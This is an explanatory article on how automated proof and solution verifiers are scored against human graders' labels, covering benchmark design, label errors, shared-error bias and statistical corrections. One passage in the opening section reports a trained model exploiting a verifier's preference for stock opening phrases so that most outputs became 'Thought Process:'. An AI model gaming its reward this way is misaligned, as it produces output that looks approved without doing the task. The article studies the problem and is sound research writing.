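# How to score automated verifiers that may be better than their human graders

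## How are verifiers scored today, and where is the circle?

An automated verifier is a model or program that reads reasoning, such as a proof, a worked solution or some code, and judges whether it is correct. Many verifiers also report the first incorrect step. Demand for them has grown with large language models, which write long, fluent solutions that sometimes contain a mistake in the middle. Checking the final answer misses some of these mistakes, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to check.

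Researchers usually score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with human graders' labels. These labels are the reference, meaning that researchers treat them as the truth. This was reasonable while verifiers were much worse than people. It becomes awkward once a verifier may be better, because a correct objection that the graders missed counts as the verifier's mistake.

The two main kinds of verifier are process reward models and prompted critics. A process reward model, or PRM, is a language model retrained to give each step of a solution a score, typically the probability that the step is correct. The name comes from the contrast between process and outcome. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared reward models trained on human judgements of the steps with others trained on whether the final answer was right.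 *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step scores together to score the whole solution. A prompted critic is a general-purpose language model with no special training in verification. A researcher gives it the problem and the numbered steps, and asks for a critique that ends in the number of the first wrong step. The two kinds now overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "generative" PRMs that write a critique first and derive the score from it.

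The simplest way to use a verifier is to have a model write many solutions to one problem and keep the one the verifier rates highest. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems this way. On Olympiad-level proofs, the gain can be slight. The small verifier trained in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) picked a correct proof from 16 candidates per problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for picking at random.

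Verifiers also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many solutions and training reinforces whatever the verifier approves. Mistakes are more dangerous here because the model can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a case in which the verifier tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs ended up being the words "Thought Process:". Verifiers are also used to check work before anyone relies on it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that put every candidate proof through 64 independent checks.

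### Where the labels come from

The best-known early collection of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. Labellers qualified by matching the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in the collection are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in training data, but a benchmark needs more accurate labels because verifiers are scored against them.

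*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions, each cut into numbered steps. The only task is to give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The models tested in the paper are long superseded, but others still copy the benchmark's design.

The problems come from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (which reach Olympiad level). Twelve open language models wrote the solutions, and another model re-divided them into steps of comparable size. The team then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. In one problem, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.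 This error is in the third step, so the label is 2, because steps are counted from zero.

Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error because the steps after it can't be clearly labeled correct or incorrect. If x is 3 but a solution has x = 2, the algebra that follows can be valid and still produce wrong results.

The graders had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They still hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved, so the team gave them the reference solutions and answers. Three experts graded each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth graded it too, until three agreed. The team discarded any solution on which five experts split two, two and one. The whole process eliminated about 30% of solutions.

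Expert agreement varied widely among the solutions that were kept. The first three experts were unanimous on 95.9% of the GSM8K solutions labeled correct, but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions labeled as containing an error. Another 26.6% of those Omni-MATH solutions got their label by a three-to-two vote. Some of this disagreement may be about where the error lies, since the experts had to agree on the exact step. Still, many of the labels are hardly settled, and agreement is lowest on the difficult problems, where a strong verifier would have the most to contribute.

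The team also deleted every solution that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts had found no error. Such cases made up fewer than 1%, mostly at Olympiad level. In these cases the answer key, which was independent of the experts' judgement, showed that they had probably missed something. The low figure is limited evidence that the experts rarely missed errors, because they had the answer key in front of them and knew that any solution with a wrong answer must contain one. They had no such warning when the final answer was correct, yet by their own count 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contain an error. The deletion rule could not reveal any further errors they missed in solutions with correct answers.

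Zheng and colleagues concede that some labels may be wrong, particularly on the Olympiad problems, and that the discarded solutions may have been too hard for their annotators to judge. So the filter that makes the labels more trustworthy may also remove the items on which a verifier could outperform people.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) uses harder problems and stricter grading. Three leading models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote step-by-step proofs for 80 problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The dataset keeps 200 of these answers, with 1,860 steps in total. Unlike in ProcessBench, graders labelled every step, which took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Each answer went through one round of grading, which took 90 minutes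 on average, and three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models, so the reference labels are not purely human.

Their instructions allow no credit for steps after an error. If step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. An assertion that X follows from Y also gets no credit unless the solution has properly justified Y.

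Newer benchmarks vary these methods. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, again used three annotators to find the first wrong step, and discarded about 15% of its data. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) used two language models to label the data first, then had people review the labels. Where the two models agreed completely, people checked only a sample of 200. The older benchmarks are still in use. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their new verifier on ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 Olympiad-level proofs with human grades.

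### What the score measures

Sensitivity is the share of truly faulty items that a verifier flags, and specificity is the share of truly sound items that it passes. Neither means much alone. A verifier that flags everything has perfect sensitivity, and one that passes everything has perfect specificity. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify therefore use the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty items and its accuracy on sound items, under the name F1:

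F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on sound)

Pandit and colleagues call this metric "balanced F1" to distinguish it from the F1 in most machine-learning papers, which combines precision and recall. They treat "correct" as the positive class, so their true positive rate is what we call specificity here, and their true negative rate is what we call sensitivity.

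The harmonic mean is low when a verifier does well on one kind of step but badly on the other. In the Hard2Verify tests, the older model GPT-4.1 passed 98.2% of the sound steps but flagged only 14.1% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of those figures is 56.2, which makes the verifier look mediocre. Their harmonic mean, the F1, is 24.7, which better reflects that it approved nearly everything.

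When the task is to name the first error, accuracy on faulty items is stricter than sensitivity, because the verifier must name the same step as the label. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the faulty answers in Hard2Verify when it only had to judge whether an answer contained an error. When it had to name the first wrong step, it matched the label on 62.7%. Some of this shortfall is failure to find the mistake, but some could be because GPT-5 chose a different, defensible step as the first error.

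Sensitivity and specificity are defined by which items are truly faulty and which are truly sound. Nobody knows this for certain, so researchers use the human labels instead. They then compute how often the verifier agrees with the graders, separately for the items the graders called faulty and those they called sound. Similarly, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a researcher who scores a model's answers against fallible human marks measures how often graders approve, which can differ from how often the model is right.

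### The circle

Suppose a solution tries to prove by induction a claim about every set of n objects. It checks the case n = 1 and then argues from n to n + 1. But step 4 picks three different objects from the set, so the argument works only when n is at least 3. It can't get from n = 1 to n = 2, and the solution proves only the first case. Three graders read it alongside the reference solution. All three pass it because the reference also uses induction, the algebra is right, and the claim is true. The solution is therefore labelled −1, meaning no error, despite the mistake in step 4.

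A verifier correctly flags step 4 and explains that the argument fails for n = 1 and n = 2. It loses a point because the item is labeled sound, while a verifier that misses the error gets the point.

To get a perfect score on a benchmark, a verifier would have to repeat all of the graders' mistakes. A verifier that made no mistakes would score below 100%, and the more labels were wrong, the lower it would score. Two verifiers could also get the same score, one because it misses errors and the other because it catches errors the graders missed. Telling them apart would require knowing who was right wherever the verifier and the graders disagree. This is circular, because the benchmark's only source of truth is the graders' labels, and those are what is in doubt.

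Some projects deliberately aim only to match human experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tunes an AI judge to reproduce experts' labels, and stops when agreement no longer improves or when the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. This makes sense if the aim is to apply the experts' own editorial standards more cheaply, but less sense for checking a proof, because whether a step follows does not depend on what its readers think.

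Expert readers of proofs do not always agree either. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% between judges who mark competition proofs as pass or fail. The paper's own two annotators graded 48 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7 and gave the same grade 58% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues regard the resulting set as a reliable gold standard, and it is careful by the norms of the field. Still, when one judge passes a proof that another fails, either one of them is wrong or they are applying different rules.

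### Why a verifier and a label disagree

Similarly, when a verifier disagrees with a label, the verifier may be wrong, the grader may be wrong, or the two may follow different labelling conventions (rules for what counts as an error).

Huang and colleagues found all three when they read proofs that the IMO-GradingBench graders had passed but the verifiers had rejected. They called an objection "nonsense" if the verifier had misunderstood the problem, "critical" if it had found a serious flaw that the graders had missed, and "minor" if it concerned a typo or an easily fixed slip, where the verdict depends on how strict the grading is. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they judged 9 critical, 9 minor and 2 nonsense. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, they judged 1 critical, 1 minor and 18 nonsense. The benchmark score counts all 40 equally as verifier errors. The exact split deserves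 some caution, because the samples are small and the people who sorted the cases had developed the method under test, but the contrast between the two models is too large for these reasons to explain.

Convention is the least obvious of the three causes. The hard case is a true step that the solution does not justify. Pandit and colleagues mark it wrong. Zheng and colleagues, in ProcessBench, count a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators did not count an omitted proof as an error if the claim was plausible and nothing false followed from it. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major mistake", meaning wrong information or a step that one would have to undo to reach the solution. The PRM800K instructions are stricter than all of these in one respect, because a correct step could still count as negative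 if it contained a computation that was not easy to verify. A verifier that follows one of these rules perfectly could therefore score badly under another.

There is some evidence that this happens. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a verifier on labels from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. The verifier beat one trained in the same way on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, but lost by 8.1 points on the fifth, ProcessBench. They suspect that the difference in labelling convention caused the loss. Over three successive snapshots of a longer training run, the verifier's flags fell before the labelled step 158, then 236, then 379 times, as we would expect if it had learned to object to unjustified steps. But they have not audited those early flags, and they also mention another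 possible explanation, which is that the solutions in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K and so favour the verifier trained on PRM800K.

Graders who agree on what is wrong with a proof can still disagree about which step to mark. When a proof overlooks a whole case, no particular sentence is false, so Hard2Verify annotators are instructed to mark the last step. A verifier that instead marks the earlier step where the cases are listed has found the same flaw, but its step number doesn't match the annotators'. When a model thinks aloud, it is also unclear whether an idea it tries and then abandons should count as an error. In the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, how to treat such exploratory reasoning was the largest single source of disagreement.

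A clearer rulebook can remove many disagreements about convention, but it cannot settle whether a grader overlooked a gap. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which describes a system for checking short answers against a reference, sorts 80 disagreements into true verifier errors, ambiguous references, questions with several valid answers, and likely mistakes in the label or reference. Its benchmark scores still use the original labels, which keeps them comparable with other published results but leaves any wrong labels in the score. Researchers have four other references: formal proof checkers such as Lean, unit tests that run a program and check its output, errors deliberately injected into correct work, and expert adjudication of cases where the verifier and label disagree.

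## How far can wrong labels distort a verifier's score?

The distortion depends on how often the graders err and on whether the verifier errs on the same items. The simpler case is when their mistakes are independent. The verifier is then equally likely to miss an error whether the graders caught it or missed it, and equally likely to flag a sound solution whether the graders accepted it or wrongly flagged it.

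### The score ceiling

Suppose 300 of 1,000 solutions contain an error. The graders have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so they catch 240 of the faulty solutions and wrongly flag 35 of the sound ones.

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Truly sound | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

A perfect verifier flags exactly the 300 faulty solutions. These include 240 of the 275 that graders labelled faulty, so its apparent sensitivity is 87.3%. It passes 665 of the 725 they labelled sound, so its apparent specificity is 91.7%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 89.4, the highest score possible for a verifier whose mistakes are independent of the graders'.

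For the general case, let p be the true share of faulty items, Sg and Cg the graders' sensitivity and specificity, and Sv and Cv the verifier's. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [p·Sg·Sv + (1 − p)(1 − Cg)(1 − Cv)] / [p·Sg + (1 − p)(1 − Cg)]

apparent specificity = [p(1 − Sg)(1 − Sv) + (1 − p)·Cg·Cv] / [p(1 − Sg) + (1 − p)·Cg]

The denominator of the first formula is the share of items that the graders flag. The numerator is the share that both the graders and the verifier flag, which includes faulty items flagged correctly and sound items flagged wrongly. The second formula does the same for items that pass. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives equivalent formulas for medical tests, where the reference is often another fallible test.

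A verifier with a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 97% has a true F1 of 96.0. Against these labels, its measured sensitivity is 83.3% and its measured specificity is 89.4%, for an F1 of 86.2. A verifier that was only as good as the graders would score 78.6, so the whole range from matching the graders to perfection spans less than 11 points.

The ceiling is lower when errors are rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 solutions are faulty, the same graders catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 45 sound ones, so the perfect verifier's apparent sensitivity drops to 80 out of 125, or 64%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) used simulations to show that measured sensitivity and specificity vary with how common faults are when the reference contains errors, although in theory they shouldn't. The same verifier can therefore score quite differently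 on two benchmarks with equally good graders.

Medical researchers have long known of this problem. Omurtag and Fenton (2012) point out in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* that it is worst when the new test is meant to be much better than the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses it partly through wording. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* separates comparison with a reference standard from comparison with any other method. The type of comparison determines which performance measures a manufacturer may report, a rule that verifier benchmarks lack.

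### Agreement does not show who is better

Suppose a verifier gives the right yes/no verdict on 96% of items and its graders on 90%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864) or both are wrong (0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004), for a total of 86.8% of items. If the verifier is instead right on 90% and the graders on 96%, they still agree on 86.8%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the verifier is better or worse than its graders.

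Comparing two verifiers with each other is safer, provided that their errors are independent of the graders'. As long as the graders are right more often than not, the more accurate verifier also agrees with them more often. Shared errors remove this protection. On a yes/no question, two parties that are both wrong must agree, so the number of agreements is:

agreements = items − verifier's errors − graders' errors + 2 × shared errors

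The last term is there because the formula has subtracted each shared error twice, although it is an agreement. Here are two verifiers tested on 1,000 verdicts, where the graders are wrong on 100:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 40 | 90 |
| Of these, shared with the graders | 4 | 50 |
| Disagreements in which the verifier is right | 96 | 50 |
| Disagreements in which the verifier is wrong | 36 | 40 |
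| Agreements with the labels | 868 | 910 |
| True accuracy | 96% | 91% |

B makes more than twice as many mistakes as A, yet it agrees with the labels 42 more times. A shares four errors with the labels, which is the number expected by chance. B would share nine by chance and agree with the labels 828 times, but it shares 50, which raises its agreements by 82 to 910. Having experts re-examine the disagreements would only partly fix this, because a verifier and the labels agree on the errors they share, so the experts would never review them.

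The effect can be much larger. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and judged it against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases. The classifier was made wrong on all of those cases too, so by the formula above, the two agree 80% of the time. In a milder example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96% because its results correlate at 0.4 with the reference's among people with the disease.

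### Why shared errors are likely

A verifier trained on human labels learns to predict what a grader would say. Careless slips do little harm here because they fall on all sorts of items and largely average out over a big training set. Habitual errors do more harm because the verifier can learn them. If graders tend to accept induction proofs without careful checking when the first case looks routine, the verifier will learn to accept such proofs too. If similar graders then label the test set, the verifier will score higher for having learned the habit.

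A prompted critic, which has had no special training on step labels, avoids that route to shared errors. But some items are harder than others for both people and models. Suppose all 100 of the graders' errors and all 40 of verifier A's fall among the hardest 500 items and are independent within that group. The graders and verifier A would then share eight errors on average instead of four.

The best-known evidence on label errors in test sets comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The study used an algorithm to find suspect labels in ten popular datasets, then had five crowd workers review each suspect item. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was about 6%, and a later expert review of a sample suggested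 that it was closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, the large model NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is automatic, since a prediction that matches a wrong label cannot also match the right one. The important finding is that the larger models had matched the wrong labels more often. The size of the effect is less certain, because ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, supplied the alternative labels that the crowd workers considered, which may have favoured the ResNets. Northcutt and colleagues also calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

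Rankings on more recent benchmarks are not always so stable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after annotation errors were corrected in a benchmark where systems turn questions into database queries. The effect was smaller in *BenchMarker* (2026), which ran 10 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Leaving out badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than leaving out the same number at random did.

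Correcting labels raises some systems' scores more than others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) re-scored fixed predictions about which meaning a word has in a sentence as lexicographers improved the labels. The scores of leading language models rose with each round of corrections, but the last round added little for systems trained specifically on labelled examples of the task. We would expect this difference if the trained systems had learned more of the old labelling mistakes, though the re-scoring does not prove that this is the cause.

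Reward models, which do a verifier's job by scoring answers, show a more direct sign of shared errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of the test items to find labels that were probably wrong. One leading reward model agreed with these labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with the test having leaked into the model's training data or with excessive tuning to the benchmark. Either would make the model's score on that benchmark too high.

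### What discarding contested items does

A benchmark that drops contested items, as ProcessBench did, has cleaner labels but keeps mostly items that people find easy to judge. This can greatly affect a comparison between a verifier and its graders.

Suppose three graders each judge 1,000 difficult proofs, and each is independently right 80% of the time. A verifier is right 95% of the time, also independently. If the benchmark keeps every proof and uses the majority verdict as the label, 104 labels are wrong. The verifier makes 50 mistakes, about half as many as the panel.

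Suppose we keep only the 520 proofs on which all three graders agree. Just eight of these have a wrong label. The verifier's score rises from 85.6% to 93.6%, much closer to its true accuracy of 95%. The filtered benchmark is therefore a better measure of the verifier alone. But on these proofs the verifier makes 26 mistakes and the panel makes eight, so the panel now looks about three times as reliable.

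The verifier's advantage was in the 480 discarded proofs, where it was right on 456 and the majority verdict was right on only 384. Real filters often discard a smaller share of proofs, and real proofs vary in difficulty, but a test restricted to unanimous items still favours the graders, because they are more often unanimous when they are right.

Correcting a benchmark can introduce the same bias. The crowd workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but Northcutt and colleagues could replace only 1,428 of them with a single agreed alternative. They left the rest out of the corrected test because the right answer was unclear. Such unclear cases may be the most interesting for a verifier of proofs.

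### Corrections and what they assume

If the graders' error rates are known, the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity can be run backwards. Let N be the number of items, L the number labelled faulty, F the number the verifier flags, and b the number it flags among those labelled sound. Then:

true sensitivity = (F × Cg − b) / (L − N × (1 − Cg))

In the 1,000-solution example, the verifier with a true sensitivity of 0.95 flags 306 solutions, of which about 77 are labelled sound. With L = 275 and Cg = 0.95, the sensitivity formula recovers the true value of 0.95. A matching formula gives specificity.

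The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the grader rates used to compute it. If a researcher assumes that the graders' specificity is 0.97, the verifier's estimated sensitivity falls to 90%, but if the researcher assumes 0.93, it comes out at an impossible 101%. In Sherwin's own example, too, changing the reference's assumed sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75 and its assumed specificity from 0.85 to 0.90 moves the new test's corrected specificity from 0.86 to 1.00.

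*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction on simulated data. The correction worked even when the new test was better than the reference, which is the case of interest here. The paper recommends using more than 200 items. The correction sometimes gave impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases were positive. It failed when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated, and the assumption that they are independent is the hardest one to defend for a verifier trained on human labels.

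It is also unclear how to get the graders' error rates. Measuring them directly requires a better reference, and researchers who had one for every item would not need the correction. Omurtag and Fenton instead infer readers' accuracy from how often the readers agree with one another. This assumes the readers err independently, so graders who all overlook the same gap will look reliable.

Another approach, latent-class analysis, treats the truth as unobserved and estimates every judge's error rates together from the pattern of verdicts. Three judges giving yes/no verdicts can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If the judges err independently, there are also seven unknowns, namely the share of faulty items and two error rates for each judge. Allowing the errors of each pair to be correlated adds six more unknowns, which is too many for the data to determine.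 *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* resolves this problem in a cancer-screening example by assuming that some of the rates are equal and some of the correlations are zero. One set of labels and one verifier give only three numbers for five unknowns, even if their errors are independent.

Researchers who use language models as judges have adopted a related correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It converts the share of answers a judge passes into an estimate of the share that are right:

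share truly right = (share passed − (1 − Sv)) / (Sv + Cv − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 70% of all answers, then about 67% of the answers are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. But they estimate those rates by comparing the judge with people, whose verdicts they treat as correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does the same. These methods can correct the score of the model being judged, but not the score of a judge that is more accurate than the people it is compared with.

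*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends the method to fallible human labels. The judge's true error rates can be recovered if the human error rates are known and the two sets of errors are independent. If the human error rates are unknown and each item has only one label, accuracy generally can't be determined without further assumptions.

The judge's error rates must also be the same where researchers measure them and where they apply them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The shared rates did not fit because the judge was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Using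 separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

A good overall score can hide such differences. The automatic scorer in Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a conventional F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The groups were small, and the reference labels came from another language model. Still, human graders' error rates probably vary in a similar way between school problems and Olympiad proofs, so using a single pair of error rates for a whole benchmark would be risky.

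A model's accuracy can be bounded without knowing the error rates. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that a model's agreement with the labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that on mislabelled items the model is right more often than it repeats the mistake. The paper also derives an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy from how often annotators agree with one another, assuming that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. For example, if many annotators agree in pairs 81% of the time, the average annotator is right at most about 90% of the time. A model that agrees with the combined labels more often than this upper limit must be better than the average annotator, though not necessarily than the panel's combined verdict.

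Verifier A easily meets the condition on mislabelled items, since it is right on 96 of the 100. Verifier B is at the limit because it is right on 50 and repeats the wrong label on the other 50, so its 91% agreement with the labels equals its true accuracy. If ten more of B's 90 errors matched wrong labels, its agreement would rise to 93% but its true accuracy would still be 91%.

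## Have verifiers already overtaken their human graders?

On some tasks, the best verifiers probably catch errors that a typical grader would miss. The evidence that they beat a careful panel is weaker, and the evidence that they beat the best available expert is weaker still.

### The plateau on ProcessBench

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared their PRM800K-trained and Lean-trained verifiers with four commercial models. Both verifiers were trained from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

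| Verifier | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no verifier training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
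| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of a verifier's accuracy on faulty answers and its accuracy on sound ones. It differs from F1, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

On ProcessBench, the small model trained on PRM800K comes within two points of the Claude models and beats GPT-5.6 Sol. On Hard2Verify, it trails the commercial models by 18 to 23 points. On IMO-GradingBench, it accepts about 79% of the proofs, although the human graders marked only 30% as fully correct. It is clearly a worse verifier than Claude Fable 5.1. Training on similar solutions may have helped it on ProcessBench, but that doesn't explain why much stronger models score no higher than about 85 there.

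Wrong labels could be limiting the verifiers' scores. If they were the whole explanation, a perfect verifier would also score about 85, so roughly 15% of the labels would have to be wrong or mark the wrong step. These bad labels are unlikely to be spread evenly, because the experts were nearly unanimous about the sound GSM8K solutions. If a perfect verifier scored 100 on GSM8K, it would have to average 80 on the other three collections, so about one label in five there would be bad. That is conceivable for the Olympiad problems, where the experts often disagreed, but it seems high for labels that needed three experts to agree, so wrong labels probably explain only part of the plateau.

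Differences in labelling convention may explain more, since Hard2Verify is stricter than ProcessBench about missing justifications. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest score of the commercial models on ProcessBench and the second highest on Hard2Verify, as we would expect of a strict verifier. The verifier trained on Lean labels shows a similar pattern. A longer training run, which also used different data, raised its Hard2Verify score from 72.8 to 79.0 but lowered its ProcessBench score from 74.9 to 72.6.

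The verifier's early flags also became more common in this run. But the training data changed during the run, so neither trend isolates the effect of convention. Even an audit of those flags might not explain the commercial models' scores.

A trained verifier learns a convention from thousands of labels, but a commercial model has to get it from the prompt, so the wording can matter a great deal. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested three published grading prompts on Olympiad-level proofs. The prompt that required a strict step-by-step check cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% and made models in general more likely to reject correct proofs.

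The commercial models also make real mistakes, though these can be hard to tell apart from differences in convention. All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs with labels from Lean. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared error. One of the 26 proofs is supposed to show that a sum of quadratics has two distinct zeros but stops before producing either, and all four models accepted every step.

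Another of the 26 shows the opposite problem. The proof pairs off numbers whose product is a perfect square, and the label puts the first error in step 5, which does the pairing. But the pairing argument is sound as written in ordinary language. The first error is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as if each pair had a different one, when two pairs can share a product, as 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both objected at step 6 and got no credit.

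So even when several strong models disagree with a label, either the label or the models could be wrong. A verifier that scores 85 on ProcessBench could be better or worse than its graders.

### Errors in published papers

People who use AI to check published mathematics can judge each error the AI reports on its merits instead of comparing it with an existing label. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

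One of the five was his own 2023 paper. The model found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain kernels, although the theorem itself still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the same error a few months earlier, so people could find it, but it had still been published. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

A flag is much easier to check than a whole paper. As Castillo-Ramirez points out, if someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can verify the claim in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof could take weeks. A reader who would never have found the error can often recognise it once it is pointed out, so people can confirm some findings of a verifier that is better than they are.

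*AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) reports a larger study of papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work without peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples.

| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
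| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% is only two papers; at the earlier rate there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. If so, the later papers contain more errors than the check found, because the writer and the checker miss some of the same ones.

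Gehrunger reports that each counterexample was verified but doesn't say whether by people or by a model. His percentages therefore warrant more caution than Castillo-Ramirez's five hand-checked flags.

Counts like these can measure precision, the share of a verifier's flags that are right, but not sensitivity, the share of errors it finds, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain. The five errors the AI found in Castillo-Ramirez's papers could be all of them or a tenth of 50, and he says he does not know how many it missed. Five flags are also too few to measure precision well. A verifier whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

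Gehrunger's method can't catch a bad proof of a true theorem, because a counterexample can only show that a theorem is false. Castillo-Ramirez seems to have had such a proof in his own paper.

Estimating how much a verifier misses requires a list of known errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, introduces one, MathErrataBench, with 717 issues in 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis. Most of the issues come from corrections that the preprints' authors made in later versions. The issues range from broken proof steps to claims in the text that go beyond what the paper proves.

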